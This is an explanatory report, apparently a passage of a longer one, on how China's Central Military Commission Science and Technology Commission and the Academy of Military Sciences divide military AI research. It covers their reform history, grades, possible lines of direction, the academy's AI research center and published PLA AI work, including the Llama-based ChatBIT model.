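# The Central Military Commission's Science and Technology Commission and the Academy of Military Sciences: who does what in Chinese military AI research

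## What are the two bodies, and how did the reforms of 2016 and 2017 change them?

The Science and Technology Commission of China's Central Military Commission (军委科技委) and the Academy of Military Sciences (军事科学院) sit at the top of the Chinese armed forces and share responsibility for new military technology, including artificial intelligence (AI). The Science and Technology Commission is a staff organ that plans and promotes defense research. The academy employs scientists and military theorists to carry out research. Both took their present form during the military reform that Xi Jinping launched at the end of 2015. The commission moved up to the top level of command in January 2016, and the academy absorbed a group of mostly technical institutes in 2017.

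The People's Liberation Army (PLA) belongs to the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), not to the state. Asia Society's *Military* (2024), a short guide to the PLA, calls it "the ultimate guarantor of CCP rule". Party leaders command it through the Central Military Commission (CMC), a small committee that Xi chairs. Every organization and post in the PLA has a grade, which is separate from an officer's personal rank and determines who can give orders to whom.

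The PLA wants to build AI into its weapons, command and operations, which it calls intelligentization (智能化). In its July 2019 defense white paper, the Chinese government wrote that intelligentized warfare is on the horizon and that military use of AI, quantum information, big data, cloud computing and the Internet of Things is accelerating (quoted in Yatsuzuka, 2021, *China's Way for an Innovation-Driven PLA*, a commentary for Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies). Neither the commission nor the academy exists only for AI.

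### The commission moves up, 2016

The Science and Technology Commission existed as a committee before its official founding. In 1982 the CMC merged three bodies for defense science and industry into a single Commission of Science, Technology and Industry for National Defense, which answered to both the CMC and the civilian government. A Science and Technology Committee provided its technical leadership. When the CMC created a General Armament Department in 1998 to run weapons programs, the committee moved to the new department, where it stayed for almost 18 years.

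The General Armament Department was one of four general departments that managed the PLA's day-to-day affairs; the others handled staff work, politics and logistics. According to *Central Military Commission Reforms* (Saunders, Ding and colleagues, 2019), the department heads sat on the CMC, where they represented their own organizations, and then oversaw how those organizations implemented its decisions. The CMC itself had a staff of only about 1,000. The four departments also served together as the headquarters of the ground forces, so they tended to favor the army's needs.

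Xi's reformers wanted a force that could fight jointly across services. They also wanted tighter party supervision over an institution with a reputation for corruption, according to analysts at the Center for the Study of Chinese Military Affairs (2016). In January 2016 the CMC replaced the four departments with 15 organs of its own: seven departments, three commissions and five offices and agencies. Most of the old armament department became the CMC's Equipment Development Department, which manages weapons development, testing and procurement. The units that had equipped the ground forces went to a new army headquarters. The department's Science and Technology Committee became one of the three commissions directly under the CMC.

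At least at first, the reform changed the commission's place in the hierarchy far more than its people or its job. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who had led the committee since 2014, stayed on as director of the commission. Cheung (2019), in *Keeping Up with the Jundui*, a study of the Chinese defense industry, describes Liu as a physicist with expertise in particle accelerators and high-power microwaves. According to Saunders and colleagues, the commission continued to advise the leadership on weapons development and to bring the armed forces together with the defense industry.

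The official record contains little on why the Science and Technology Commission was kept out of the Equipment Development Department, where most of its former colleagues went. At a press conference on January 11, 2016, available in English as Xinhua's *The Ministry of National Defense press conference on Central Military Commission restructuring* (2016), a reporter asked the ministry's spokesman, Wu Qian, what the commission was for. Wu said it would "help boost strategic management of national defense science", promote independent innovation and coordinate the integration of civilian and military technology. He did not say why this required a separate organ, and at the same press conference he said the Equipment Development Department also conducted research and development.

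The reasons on offer therefore come from outside analysts:

- Saunders and colleagues stress military-civil fusion, the policy of sharing technology, people and money between civilian and military research. An organ at CMC level is better placed to deal with civilian ministries and companies, and can give high-level guidance to the whole system of military research and testing.
- Cheung reads the promotion as a sign that Xi was serious about original, high-end research, as opposed to absorbing foreign technology, and wanted a high-level body to coordinate it. Cheung labels these thoughts initial and speculative.
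- There is also the reform's general logic. Training, mobilization and strategic planning likewise rose from inside a general department to become separate CMC organs, and Saunders and colleagues explain that this gave the CMC's chairman and vice chairmen direct oversight of them, with no department head in between to obstruct. The same reasoning fits the commission, though that is an inference.

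A simpler factor was probably that a department that has to buy and deliver weapons has a strong incentive to favor projects that are nearly ready, so speculative research tends to lose out. This is consistent with Yatsuzuka's reading of the division, in which the commission appears to concentrate on military uses of cutting-edge technology while cooperating with the Equipment Development Department on weapons.

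The 2019 white paper contains the fullest official statement of the commission's duties. As Yatsuzuka summarizes it, the commission administers the strategy for defense science and technology, leads cutting-edge innovation, and promotes military-civil fusion in science and technology. Wu had described almost exactly the same duties three and a half years earlier. All of them involve guiding work in science and technology, and none requires the commission to run a laboratory.

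Little is public about its internal structure. An online encyclopedia entry lists a general bureau (综合局), a Science and Technology Innovation Bureau (科技创新局) and a Science and Technology Strategy Bureau (科技战略局). The names fit the duties described in the white paper well, but the list has no citation and is not backed by an official chart.

### One body, several English names

English-language writers disagree on what to call the commission. The Chinese word 委员会 can mean either "commission" or "committee", and Cheung uses "CMC Science and Technology Committee" where most others use "commission". The encyclopedia entry just mentioned calls it the "Science and Technology Department", which could mean the PLA has renamed it.

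The commission has probably not been renamed a department. The entry's Chinese abbreviation, 军委科技委, still ends in the character for "commission". An article in PLA Daily (2021), the PLA's official newspaper, gives the full name as 中央军委科学技术委员会 but describes the body as a new "functional department" (职能部门) of the CMC, so Chinese writers do use "department" as a generic word for it without implying a new title. More recently, Kim (2026), in *Science and Technology Commission of the CMC*, used the old name in both languages. Kim's work is self-published and weak evidence for anything beyond usage, but it would be odd for Kim to miss a formal renaming in a book on the commission.

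Two other organizations are easy to confuse with the CMC's Science and Technology Commission. One is the party's Central Science and Technology Commission, which was set up in 2023 and oversees the national science system, including civilian research. Cheung (2025) abbreviates its name to CSTC in *China's Competitive Model for Strategic Science, Technology, and Innovation Development*, but Cheung's 2019 study used CSTC for the military commission. The other is a steering committee for military scientific research that the CMC set up in early 2017. Chan, citing a state television documentary, reported its existence in *Chinese military sets up hi-tech weapons research agency modelled on US body*. A writer for The Diplomat (2017) found its role unclear because official information was lacking.

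### The academy before 2017

The PLA founded the academy in March 1958 to develop a military science on Marxist foundations. By 2002 it had about 500 researchers, which made it the PLA's largest research institution, but very few of them were weapons engineers. According to *China's "New" Academy of Military Science*, a 2019 China Brief article by Joel Wuthnow of the US National Defense University, the academy's fundamental purpose was to write doctrine, the internal guidelines on how to use military forces, from small-unit tactics up to strategy. It also published *The Science of Military Strategy* and the journal *China Military Science*, and drafted China's defense white papers. Its staff prepared reports for the military leadership and speeches for senior officers. The academy took its assignments from the CMC and reported directly to it, as it still did after the reform.

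The academy's own books showed the weakness of this arrangement. Wuthnow points out that the 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy* had almost nothing on AI, quantum computing, big data or robotics. The gap is partly excusable, because some of these technologies were new and their military uses uncertain. But the people who wrote doctrine also had little if any contact with the PLA's scientists, let alone civilian ones.

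### The reorganization of 2017

The academy's turn came as part of a wider overhaul of military education and research. In February 2017 the PLA had 74 schools besides the academy. By the end of June it had merged 31 of them into others, which left 43, according to Defense Ministry figures in Zhao (2017), in *Keep eye to future, Xi urges*, a *China Daily* report. (Yatsuzuka gives the change as 77 "research institutes" cut to 44. The closing figure matches Zhao's 43 schools plus the academy, so these were almost certainly teaching institutions for the most part, and the number should not pass for a cull of laboratories.)

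On July 19, 2017, at a ceremony in the CMC's headquarters in Beijing, Xi presented flags to the leaders of three rebuilt institutions: the academy, the National Defense University, and the National University of Defense Technology, the PLA's main technical university. He told the academy to adapt to new conditions in research and to strengthen innovation across organizations and disciplines. He also asked it to become a "world-class military scientific research institution" and to hold to "the close integration of military theory and military S&T", according to the official text quoted in China Brief.

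The choice of president also suggested a turn toward technology at the academy, which had mainly produced doctrine. Lieutenant General Yang Xuejun was a computer scientist who had been chief designer of the Tianhe-1 supercomputer and had run the National University of Defense Technology since 2011. His predecessor at the academy, Zheng He, moved to the National Defense University.

The academy then changed its internal structure within weeks. Six research institutes joined it which, by Wuthnow's account, had belonged to the former general departments. The academy's existing departments, which worked mainly on theory, survived inside two new institutes. That made eight:

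| Institute | Chinese name | Origin, by Wuthnow's account |
|---|---|---|
| War Institute | 战争研究院 | The academy's own departments |
| Military Political Work Institute | 军队政治工作研究院 | The academy's own departments |
| Military Medicine Institute | 军事医学研究院 | Former general departments |
| System Engineering Institute | 系统工程研究院 | Former general departments |
| National Innovation Institute of Defense Technology | 国防科技创新研究院 | Former general departments |
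| Military Legal Systems Institute | 军事法制研究院 | Former general departments |
| Chemical Defense Institute | 防化研究院 | Former general departments |
| National Defense Engineering Institute | 国防工程研究院 | Former general departments |

Five of the six institutes that the reform added to the Academy of Military Sciences were scientific or technical, and the sixth worked on military law. One of these, the National Innovation Institute of Defense Technology, whose name has several English versions, houses the academy's AI research center. The academy's structure also includes a graduate department, an evaluation center and an information center. The reform lowered the academy's grade by one level, even as its size and scope grew.

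The System Engineering Institute then opened a joint center with a systems-engineering academy in the space industry, and the Academy of Military Sciences began working with Guangzhou University on robotics and "intelligent manufacturing". Wuthnow writes that a program for young civilian graduates brought in 120 researchers in 2017. *China enlists top scientists in mission to become military tech superpower*, a South China Morning Post article citing PLA Daily, also reports 120 researchers, more than 95 percent of them with doctorates, but says they came from commands across the armed forces to work on military uses of AI and quantum technology. If these are the same researchers, at least one account is wrong. The difference matters because hiring civilians adds to the PLA's talent, while transferring officers concentrates talent it already had.

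By 2021 the academy presented itself as a broad scientific institution. In its official profile, available as Peking University's *军事科学院简介* (2021), it claims 25 members of China's two national academies of science and engineering, six national key laboratories and more than 200 military and provincial ones. It says it leads the country in life sciences, big data, new energy and special materials. The profile does not list AI among these fields, but a single page is weak evidence of the academy's priorities.

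### Joining theory to technology

According to the profile, the academy's task is to innovate in military theory, defense technology and the way the PLA organizes research. *President calls for stronger military science studies* (Zhang, 2018) reports that Xi had set the same agenda on a visit in May 2018. The work on defense technology could have gone ahead without any reorganization because, as Wuthnow argues, the six institutes already had their projects under way and would have continued them whichever organization they belonged to. The merger could, however, add contact between the people who develop technology and the people who decide how the PLA will fight.

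PLA writers had wanted this for some time. In 2014 Zhao Xiaozhuo, a scholar at the academy, praised the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz for taking the idea of a "center of gravity" from Newtonian physics, and the US military for writing new technology into its doctrine. In 2018 another academy scholar called in the party journal *Qiushi* for "deep integration" of theoretical and technical research, with more quantitative analysis in theoretical work. Such integration likely matters for AI because software that recommends targets or plans a campaign builds in assumptions about how commanders should decide. Its designers need to understand doctrine, and doctrine writers need to know what the software can do.

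The merger's early results were modest. State media credited the War Institute with a joint operations laboratory that built new models for computer-assisted wargames within months, the kind of work the merger was meant to produce. But people at the academy told Wuthnow that scholars still worked largely in their own communities, at scattered sites in and outside Beijing, and there were few public examples of institutes cooperating. Wuthnow suggested watching for institutes that move closer together and for publications with authors from more than one institute. His assessment dates from early 2019, about 18 months after the merger, which is too early to apply it to the academy today.

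## Does the commission direct the academy's research?

The Science and Technology Commission probably cannot give the Academy of Military Sciences orders, but it could direct research there by setting the plans that the academy's scientists follow, funding their projects, or advising the leaders who command them. The evidence is weakest for funding.

### Orders

Both bodies report to the CMC, which assigns the academy its work. It is unclear who within the CMC does this, because "the CMC" can mean only the few leaders who sit on the committee, or it can include their staff organs, among them the commission. If the academy's scientists received their tasks through the commission, the commission might direct their research in practice, even though both bodies formally had the same superior.

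The two bodies' grades offer a partial check. The PLA has 15 grades in all. Exovera's *PLA as Organization v3.0* (2024), the summary of a conference of PLA specialists, lists the grade of every CMC organ. From highest to lowest:

| Grade | CMC organs |
|---|---|
| CMC member | Joint Staff Department; Political Work Department; Discipline Inspection Commission |
| Theater command leader | Logistic Support Department; Equipment Development Department |
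| Theater command deputy leader | General Office; Training and Administration Department; National Defense Mobilization Department; Politics and Law Commission; **Science and Technology Commission** |
| Corps leader | The five remaining offices and agencies |

The reform lowered the academy's grade from theater command leader to theater command deputy leader, as Wuthnow wrote in China Brief in 2019, and made the same change to the National Defense University's grade. That would give the academy and the commission the same grade, so neither could command the other on grade alone.

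The academy may since have regained its old grade. Beijing Review reported that in June 2023 Xi promoted Ling Huanxin, the academy's political commissar, to full general, the highest rank for serving officers. A political commissar is the senior party officer in a PLA organization and leads it jointly with its military head. At this level, an officer's rank is a fair guide to grade. The China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research body, says that under an older career path, a lieutenant general reached the grade of military region leader, the forerunner of theater command leader, about three years before becoming a full general. More recently, the two promotions have come at the same time. On either path, a full general should hold a grade above the one Wuthnow gave for the academy.

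The commission's former directors ranked lower. Liu Guozhi was a lieutenant general, and his successor, Zhao Xiaozhe, was a vice admiral, the naval equivalent. Both ranks fit the grade in Exovera's list.

The simplest explanation is that the CMC raised the academy's grade again between 2019 and 2023. Alternatively, Ling may have held a higher personal grade than the post required, or the 2017 cut may have been more limited than Wuthnow's account implies. One promotion is only indirect evidence that the academy's grade changed, and it cannot show when. The commission does not rank above the academy under any of these explanations.

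A staff organ can still have power over an institution that it does not outrank, if the CMC has put it in charge of the relevant business. According to Exovera, the Training and Administration Department oversees every PLA college and university, including the National Defense University, which by Wuthnow's account had the same grade as the department in 2019. The General Office has the same grade as the Science and Technology Commission, yet nearly every document to or from the CMC's leaders passes through it.

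The official descriptions of the commission's duties, from 2016 and 2019, do not mention supervising research institutes. They cover strategy, innovation and military-civil fusion, which are broad enough to include some supervision. Yatsuzuka, the one source that identifies who leads the academy's research, names a different body, the steering committee discussed below.

Personal standing may have mattered as much as grade. Liu and Zhao each sat on the party's Central Committee and belonged to one of China's two national academies of science and engineering, according to Caixin's *中国工程院撤下军委科技委原主任、海军中将赵晓哲院士简历* (2026). Directors like that could probably get a hearing from scientists they had no power to command. By August 2026, though, both names had disappeared from the academies' membership lists. On October 29 a communiqué from the Central Committee listed Zhao among 16 punished military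 figures, as Radio Free Asia reported in *五中全会公布处分大批军工领导* (2026). (Radio Free Asia calls Zhao the commission's deputy director, a post that Zhao held earlier. Caixin's "former director" is more likely to be right.)

The purges have also thinned the leadership above both bodies. Lin Ying-yu, a scholar at Tamkang University in Taiwan, told Radio Free Asia that Zhang Shengmin was the only member left on the CMC, presumably not counting Xi as chairman. Zhang's field is party discipline. He and Xi seem unlikely to choose research projects themselves, so staff organs and institutes may have more say than before. They could instead have less. Saunders and colleagues reported in 2019, citing a PLA source, that many of Xi's senior appointees were reluctant to make decisions and passed them upward. Officers who have just seen their superiors purged may be even more inclined to wait for instructions.

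### Plans and money

The commission's best official claim to direct research is its role in planning. It administers the strategy for defense science and technology, so it presumably has a say in which fields get attention, including at the academy.

The Science and Technology Commission does not control the whole research process. According to Saunders and colleagues, the CMC's Strategic Planning Office manages military budgets and the systems for evaluating projects, and the Logistics Support Department helps manage budgets and pay out funds. The Equipment Development Department does its own research and testing. A proposal the commission favored could therefore still depend on decisions by other organs.

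It is hard to establish how much the commission itself spends or how it selects projects. Kim writes that primary sources on its budget, staff and projects remain thin. Even proof that the commission paid for a project at the academy would show only that the commission wanted the project done and the academy was willing to do it. Showing that the commission directed the academy's research as a whole would require knowing what share of the work it funded and whether the academy could turn that work down. Funding acknowledgements in scientific papers can identify a sponsor, but they seldom provide either piece of information.

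The scale of the academy's work makes close control unlikely. In May 2018 PLA Daily claimed that the academy had more than 3,300 research tasks under way, a figure that Wuthnow quotes in China Brief. Official media had an incentive to make the new academy look busy, and a "task" could be anything from a weapons project to a short paper. But even a much smaller number would be too many for a staff organ to choose one by one. The CMC's organs also had limited staff. According to Exovera, half the people in the four old general departments left the military in the reform, and the rest had to fill all 15 new organs and an army headquarters.

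A speaker at Exovera's conference reviewed papers published by organizations within the CMC and found that less than a quarter were technical. The speaker took this as support for the view that the CMC concentrates on "overall management" and leaves technical breakthroughs to others. Publication counts are a crude measure for a secretive institution, but the finding is consistent with the other evidence, which suggests that the commission deals with broad research fields and priorities.

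Liu Guozhi's public case for military AI is an example of work at that level. In remarks probably made in 2017, Liu said that AI would speed up military change and lead to a profound military revolution, altering equipment, ways of fighting and how a military generates combat power. The Government of Canada's *Chinese military innovation in emerging technologies*, which relays the remarks, also quotes Liu's warning that "if you don't disrupt, you'll be disrupted!" Liu urged the PLA to seize the chance for 弯道超车, literally "overtaking on the bend". The racing phrase expresses the hope that a country that is behind can pass the leader when the technology changes direction, instead of catching up by the same route.

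No official was better placed to make this argument for intelligentization, but the commission did not put AI on the PLA's agenda by itself. According to the Government of Canada, a Politburo study session discussed a "new military revolution" driven partly by AI in August 2014, well before the commission moved up to the CMC. The Joint Staff Department separately called for AI in planning, decision support and operational command. The academy's 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy* had almost nothing on AI as such, but it alluded to the first signs of "unmanned, intangible, silent warfare" and to a later shift toward intelligentization.

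So the academy did not need the commission to tell it that AI was important. If the commission influenced the academy's AI research, it more likely did so by affecting which kinds of AI got support and how quickly. Liu's remarks are too general to show that it did.

### Advice and the steering committee

The commission could influence the academy indirectly through its advice to the PLA's leaders. If the commission recommended a line of research and the CMC agreed, the CMC could then assign the work to the academy. To outsiders, this would look much like direction by the commission, although the CMC could reject the advice at any point.

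The academy has its own access to the same leaders. According to a 2018 PLA Daily account quoted in China Brief, the academy had sent more than 100 "high-end research reports" to higher authorities. It may therefore compete with the commission as an adviser on future technology, as well as carrying out the research.

The CMC also has a Military Science Research Steering Committee (军事科学研究指导委员会), which state television revealed on July 24, 2017. Adam Ni, then at the Australian National University, wrote in The Diplomat's *China Reveals New Military Technology Agency* that the committee would report directly to the CMC and that, with the Science and Technology Commission, it formed the "top-level architecture" of military innovation. Ni explicitly speculated that the committee might pick out promising projects early, set priorities for the research community or help bring in private companies.

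Wuthnow and Yatsuzuka describe the committee differently. Wuthnow mentions a high-level CMC commission, set up in 2017, that was to set principles for reforming military research across the PLA. This is almost certainly the same committee, since both writers cite July 25, 2017 coverage in the newspaper *Cankao Xiaoxi*. But Yatsuzuka, relying on the 2019 defense white paper, gives it the larger and more permanent job of leading research at the academy, the National Defense University and the National University of Defense Technology. Yatsuzuka infers that the commission deals mainly with applied research for equipment, while the committee leads military research more broadly, including basic and theoretical work.

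If that is right, the CMC created a body other than the Science and Technology Commission specifically to lead the academy's research, which largely answers the question. But Yatsuzuka's sentence also calls the committee "the leading research institute" for a broad range of military sciences, which fits the academy but is an odd description of a committee. The two may have been confused in summary or translation.

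It is also unclear whether the committee is still active. In 2021, Yatsuzuka described it as a working body. Exovera's 2024 list of CMC organs does not include it, but this is weak evidence that it has stopped meeting. The list covers the standing staff organs, so it may leave out a high-level committee that meets only occasionally. It also omits the leading group that the CMC set up in 2014 to guide the military reform.

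### How good is the comparison with DARPA?

Writers have compared both the steering committee and the commission to the U.S. Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). DARPA has no laboratories of its own. Its program managers, who come from outside the agency for limited terms, choose projects and pay universities, companies and other laboratories to carry them out.

The comparison with DARPA matters because DARPA directs research almost entirely through money. It cannot give a university orders, but it can offer a contract and later decline to renew it. If the commission or the committee worked this way, it would direct the academy roughly as a client directs a contractor.

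Little evidence supports comparing the steering committee to DARPA. After the television documentary, Ni and the South China Morning Post both described the committee as modeled on DARPA. But according to The Diplomat, the documentary cited DARPA's achievements to argue that technological innovation had become decisive in military competition, which does not show that the committee copies DARPA's methods. Yatsuzuka reasons that the committee might finance and allocate projects if it does follow DARPA, but this inference assumes the comparison and so cannot support it. Yatsuzuka adds that it is unclear whether people move between the committee and the private sector as they do at DARPA.

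Yu Chuanxin and others at the academy's Military-Civil Fusion Research Center thought China should learn from DARPA without imitating it exactly. By Yatsuzuka's account, they found in a 2018 book that DARPA did not reconcile the needs of different services well, had trouble with technology transfer, and lacked a comprehensive system.

The commission is a closer match to DARPA, at least in purpose. It looks for military uses of frontier technology and is separate from the department that buys weapons. It also openly recruited civilian researchers in 2021. But Kim warns against treating the two as equivalents, and that seems right. The commission administers a strategy for all of defense science and advises the leadership on it, which DARPA does not do for the Pentagon, so the commission probably has more influence over policy. Whether it has anything like DARPA's freedom to back a risky idea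 and drop it two years later would depend on how it handles money.

### Two readings

The evidence suggests that the commission influences the academy's research but does not run it. The commission promotes certain fields, makes the case for them to the CMC and may pay for particular projects. The CMC gives the academy its formal tasks, and the academy's institutes probably decide many of the details themselves.

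The strongest rival interpretation is that the steering committee directs the academy's research on the CMC's behalf, and that the commission has little to do with that research outside weapons technology. Grades don't rule this out, because the committee would be acting for the CMC itself. The white paper, an official document, also supports this interpretation if Yatsuzuka summarized it correctly. The main weakness is that there is so little evidence of the committee's work, given how large its job would be.

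The two readings overlap. The commission could strongly influence the academy's research through the committee, which outranked them both, if the commission's director sat on the committee or the commission's staff prepared its business. A list of the committee's members would do more to settle this than further evidence about grades.

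## What do the National Innovation Institute of Defense Technology and its AI research center do?

The National Innovation Institute of Defense Technology (国防科技创新研究院) is the part of the Academy of Military Sciences that works on new and unproven technology. In early 2019, its Artificial Intelligence Research Center (人工智能研究中心) was doing basic research on machine learning for robots, swarms, communications and cybersecurity. Both bodies' current work is harder to identify because the academy's scientists still publish on AI but often don't name their institute.

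### Where the institute fits in the academy

The institute and five others joined the academy in the 2017 reorganization, probably around September. The academy's System Engineering Institute, which joined in the same round, was founded that month, according to its recruitment notice (军事科学院系统工程研究院, 2026).

The institute's name is the best clue to its purpose. Most of the academy's other technical institutes have a fixed subject, such as medicine, chemical defense or military engineering. "Defense technology innovation" is broad enough that the academy could use the institute to start work in fields that had no institute of their own, including AI.

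Its closest counterpart is the System Engineering Institute, which studies how the parts of a force fit together. Their work probably overlaps, because the System Engineering Institute says it does laboratory research as well as overall design, and claims to work in 32 of the main disciplines in China's classification of academic fields.

Sources disagree about the institute's parent organization. In *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Gregory Allen calls the institute a subsidiary of the National University of Defense Technology. Wuthnow, writing at about the same time, lists it among the academy's eight institutes. Wuthnow is more likely to be right because his article is about how the academy is organized, while Allen covers the institute in one paragraph of a much broader report.

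Allen's mistake is understandable, because Dai Huadong, who led the AI research center, was also a professor in the university's College of Computer Science, and the academy's new president had just come from running the university. Some of the institute's AI researchers may also have come from the university, even if the institute itself grew out of the former general departments, as Wuthnow says.

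### The two centers

According to Allen, the institute founded two research centers in Beijing in early 2018. Dai led the AI research center and Yan Ye led the Unmanned Systems Research Center. A year later each had more than 100 research staff, and both were growing quickly.

Allen thought this made the institute one of the largest government AI research organizations in the world. It was still small compared with the leading companies. SenseTime, a Chinese computer vision company, had about 600 full-time researchers, and Google's DeepMind had about 700 staff in all roles and spent more than $400 million a year. Allen did not estimate the AI research center's budget because Chinese-trained AI researchers earned much less than Western ones, which makes head count a poor guide to spending.

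Allen does not say where the staff numbers came from. He made four trips to China in the second half of 2018 and met leaders of its military AI research organizations, so he may well have heard the numbers from them. Those leaders were in a position to know, but also had a reason to impress an American visitor.

*Artificial Intelligence Technology and China's Defense System*, an article on the US Air Force's Air University site, also says that the Ministry of National Defense established the two centers, but it most likely repeats Allen rather than independently confirming the account. Its wording is very close to Allen's, and both credit the ministry, which is odd for an institute whose parent reports to the CMC.

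The staff figures fit other evidence on timing. In 2017, 120 researchers joined the academy. If they came to work on AI and quantum technology, as the South China Morning Post reported, they could have made up much of the two centers' first staff.

Allen describes the AI research center's work as basic research on dual-use (civilian and military) technology. Its staff applied machine learning to robotics, swarm networking (how large groups of drones or robots communicate), wireless communications and cybersecurity. He thought the center probably also did classified work for the military and the intelligence services. If so, its publications were an incomplete record of its work even in 2019.

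This information is almost eight years old. A center that grew from nothing to 100 researchers in a year could since have doubled in size, merged with its neighbor or stopped growing, and Dai and Yan may have left.

### A name that is hard to follow

It is unclear whether the PLA has since renamed or split the institute. A change in the English name is weak evidence, because "National Innovation Institute of Defense Technology" and "Defense Innovation Institute" are both reasonable translations of the same Chinese title. An author who switches from one to the other has not necessarily changed employer, and a reader who searches for only one will miss papers and may wrongly conclude that the institute has stopped publishing. A dated official document with a different Chinese name would be much better evidence.

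PLA media make the institute harder to follow by leaving out the names of institutes. On July 29, 2026, PLA Daily published a long interview on AI with Zhang Shuangxi and described him as a researcher at 军事科学院某院, "a certain institute of the Academy of Military Sciences". Zhang may work at the innovation institute, but nothing in the interview confirms this or rules it out.

Zhang said almost nothing about military work in China. Zhang's military examples were a US budget of more than $13 billion for unmanned systems in fiscal year 2026 and Russian efforts to make such equipment resistant to jamming. When discussing China, Zhang talked about medical imaging, factory inspection, traffic control and weather warnings.

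Zhang named three weaknesses in Chinese AI:

- The country has a thin base of original theory and algorithms, even though it is quick to build applications.
- Some advanced computing chips, high-end sensors and components for extreme environments are still not good enough.
- Some research never leaves the laboratory, because the path from theory to prototype to mass production is not smooth.

The reporter had asked about shortcomings that a national science conference had already acknowledged, so they were safe to discuss. The last weakness is still relevant to any research institute that depends on others to turn its prototypes into equipment, but Zhang was talking about China as a whole and did not apply the point to the academy.

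The academy does not hide all its institutes this way. Its System Engineering Institute advertises under its own name and lists a telephone number and a count of its prizes. PLA Daily's reticence may therefore have more to do with Zhang's field, or the newspaper's own rules, than with a general policy of secrecy at the academy.

### Recruiting soldiers and civilians

The academy looks for AI researchers among new graduates, some of whom become officers. In a September 2024 notice on Central South University's careers site, the academy's recruiters (军事科学院, 2024) invited science and engineering students from China's leading universities to enlist and continue their studies at the academy. Applicants had to pass a medical examination and a political assessment. Those who did not qualify for enlistment but met the academic standard could enroll as civilian graduate students.

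The notice came from a single research team that builds systems for testing AI, tracing the origins of software code and finding vulnerabilities. The team also helps write standards for supply-chain security and for technology that China can control itself. This work is quite different from the robots and swarms that Allen described. An army that plans to use AI built on other people's code needs to know whether that code is safe, and the academy evidently had people working on this by 2024.

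The recruiters did not name the team's institute, but they listed AI as one of the academy's main research fields. The academy's 2021 profile had not included AI among the fields in which it claimed to lead the country. The change may reflect new priorities, or just the audience, since a team that wants computer scientists will naturally mention AI. The recruiters asked applicants to write to a free commercial email address, which suggests that the team drafted the notice itself.

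Civilian employees are recruited through a more centralized system. The CMC's Political Work Department (中央军委政治工作部) runs an open recruitment round for management and technical posts across the PLA, and its *2026年军队文职人员公开招考公告* sets out the terms for 2026. New graduates and experienced workers can apply, but serving soldiers cannot, and there are limits on working in a unit where a close relative is in charge. The System Engineering Institute tells applicants that its civilian posts, application forms and results appear only on the PLA's official recruitment site.

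If the innovation institute hires civilian staff the same way, it has much less freedom than a company that can make a good engineer an offer within a week. This may be one reason for the academy to work through joint centers.

### The center in Tianjin

One such center, the Tianjin Binhai Artificial Intelligence Military-Civil Fusion Center, is in the coastal Binhai district of Tianjin, a port city southeast of Beijing. According to Kania (2020), in *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation*, it was set up in partnership with the academy. It works on autonomy and on coordinating unmanned systems, such as undersea drones.

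Kania names the academy as the partner but does not say which institute is involved. The innovation institute is the obvious candidate, because its two Beijing centers work on almost exactly the same subjects as the Tianjin center. Tianjin is also a sensible place to work on undersea drones because it is a port city.

A joint center of this kind can provide a military institute with buildings and money from a local government, and if it is outside the PLA's personnel system, it can hire people who don't want to enlist. In return, the local government gets a research center that may attract companies. Kania's survey of Chinese weapons research describes the Tianjin center in a single sentence, which doesn't make clear whether the center works on these terms.

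### What the academy's AI researchers publish

PLA researchers write a good deal about AI in open journals. For a study of how the PLA is adopting AI, RAND (2026) collected more than 100 articles published in 16 PLA-affiliated journals between January 2024 and July 2025.

A useful guide to this literature is Sunny Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*. (This is not the Cheung who studies the Chinese defense industry.) The work by authors from the academy and elsewhere in the PLA falls into a few types:

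- **Studies of military needs.** Zhao Qingtian and three colleagues, whom Sunny Cheung describes as academy experts, considered what the PLA could do with systems like ChatGPT. Their ideas included producing media content to influence public narratives and undermine an enemy's morale.
- **Frameworks.** Zhang Long and four colleagues set out the key technologies for military models and a scheme for evaluating them. Sunny Cheung cites their paper for the view that such models should help commanders plan missions and combine satellite data, cyber intelligence and intercepted communications.
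- **Reviews of a technology**, which survey existing models and suggest military uses.
- **Working models**, which the authors have trained and tested.

Only the last type shows that the researchers can build something. The others are evidence of what interests PLA researchers, and they take much less work to produce.

Lei, Wu and Wang (2026), *多模态大模型在军事智能中的研究与启示*, is a recent review of multimodal models, which process images, sound and other data as well as text. Its English title uses "military intelligence" for 军事智能, which here means military AI, not intelligence gathering. The review, which presents no new system to test, traces how these models developed, explains how researchers have improved the data and the networks, and analyzes how five typical models might be used in future combat.

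The paper's first author, Lei, is listed at Unit 69218, a PLA field unit in Urumqi, in China's far west. Wu, the corresponding author, and Wang are listed at "Military Science, Beijing 100091", which is almost certainly the academy with part of its name missing. The affiliations show that a field unit and the academy worked together, but not which of the academy's institutes was involved or how the collaboration came about. Lei might be a former student of Wu's who was later posted to Urumqi, or the unit might have asked the academy for help.

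The next step in tracing a sponsor would normally be to check the funding acknowledgement, where authors name a grant program and often a project number. This would not reveal much for a review, which costs little beyond the authors' time. An experimental paper's acknowledgement is more informative because it can show who paid for part of the work. Even then, the researchers may have chosen the topic themselves and applied for money afterwards. Their employer often pays for their salaries and computers from its regular budget, which researchers seldom mention in acknowledgements.

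### ChatBIT, a military model built on Llama

The best-known model with authors from the academy is ChatBIT, which six researchers described in the journal *National Defense Technology* in 2024. They started from Llama-13B, a language model whose weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) the US company Meta had released to researchers. They adapted it to answer questions about military subjects and help analyze open-source intelligence, which is drawn from public material.

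Sunny Cheung says the underlying model was based on Llama 2, but the details given (a training corpus of one trillion tokens and a Meta paper from February 2023) fit the original Llama. Either model was old by the time Cheung's article appeared in November 2024, since Meta had already released Llama 3.1 and 3.2.

The team probably used low-rank adaptation, since Sunny Cheung cites the ChatBIT paper when explaining the technique. Researchers keep an original weight matrix *W* fixed and train two much smaller matrices, *B* and *A*. The adapted model then uses *W* + *BA* instead of *W*. A typical square matrix in Llama-13B has 5,120 rows and columns, or about 26 million numbers. If *B* has eight columns and *A* has eight rows, there are only about 82,000 numbers to train, roughly 0.3 percent as many. A small team can therefore adapt the model without a large computing budget.

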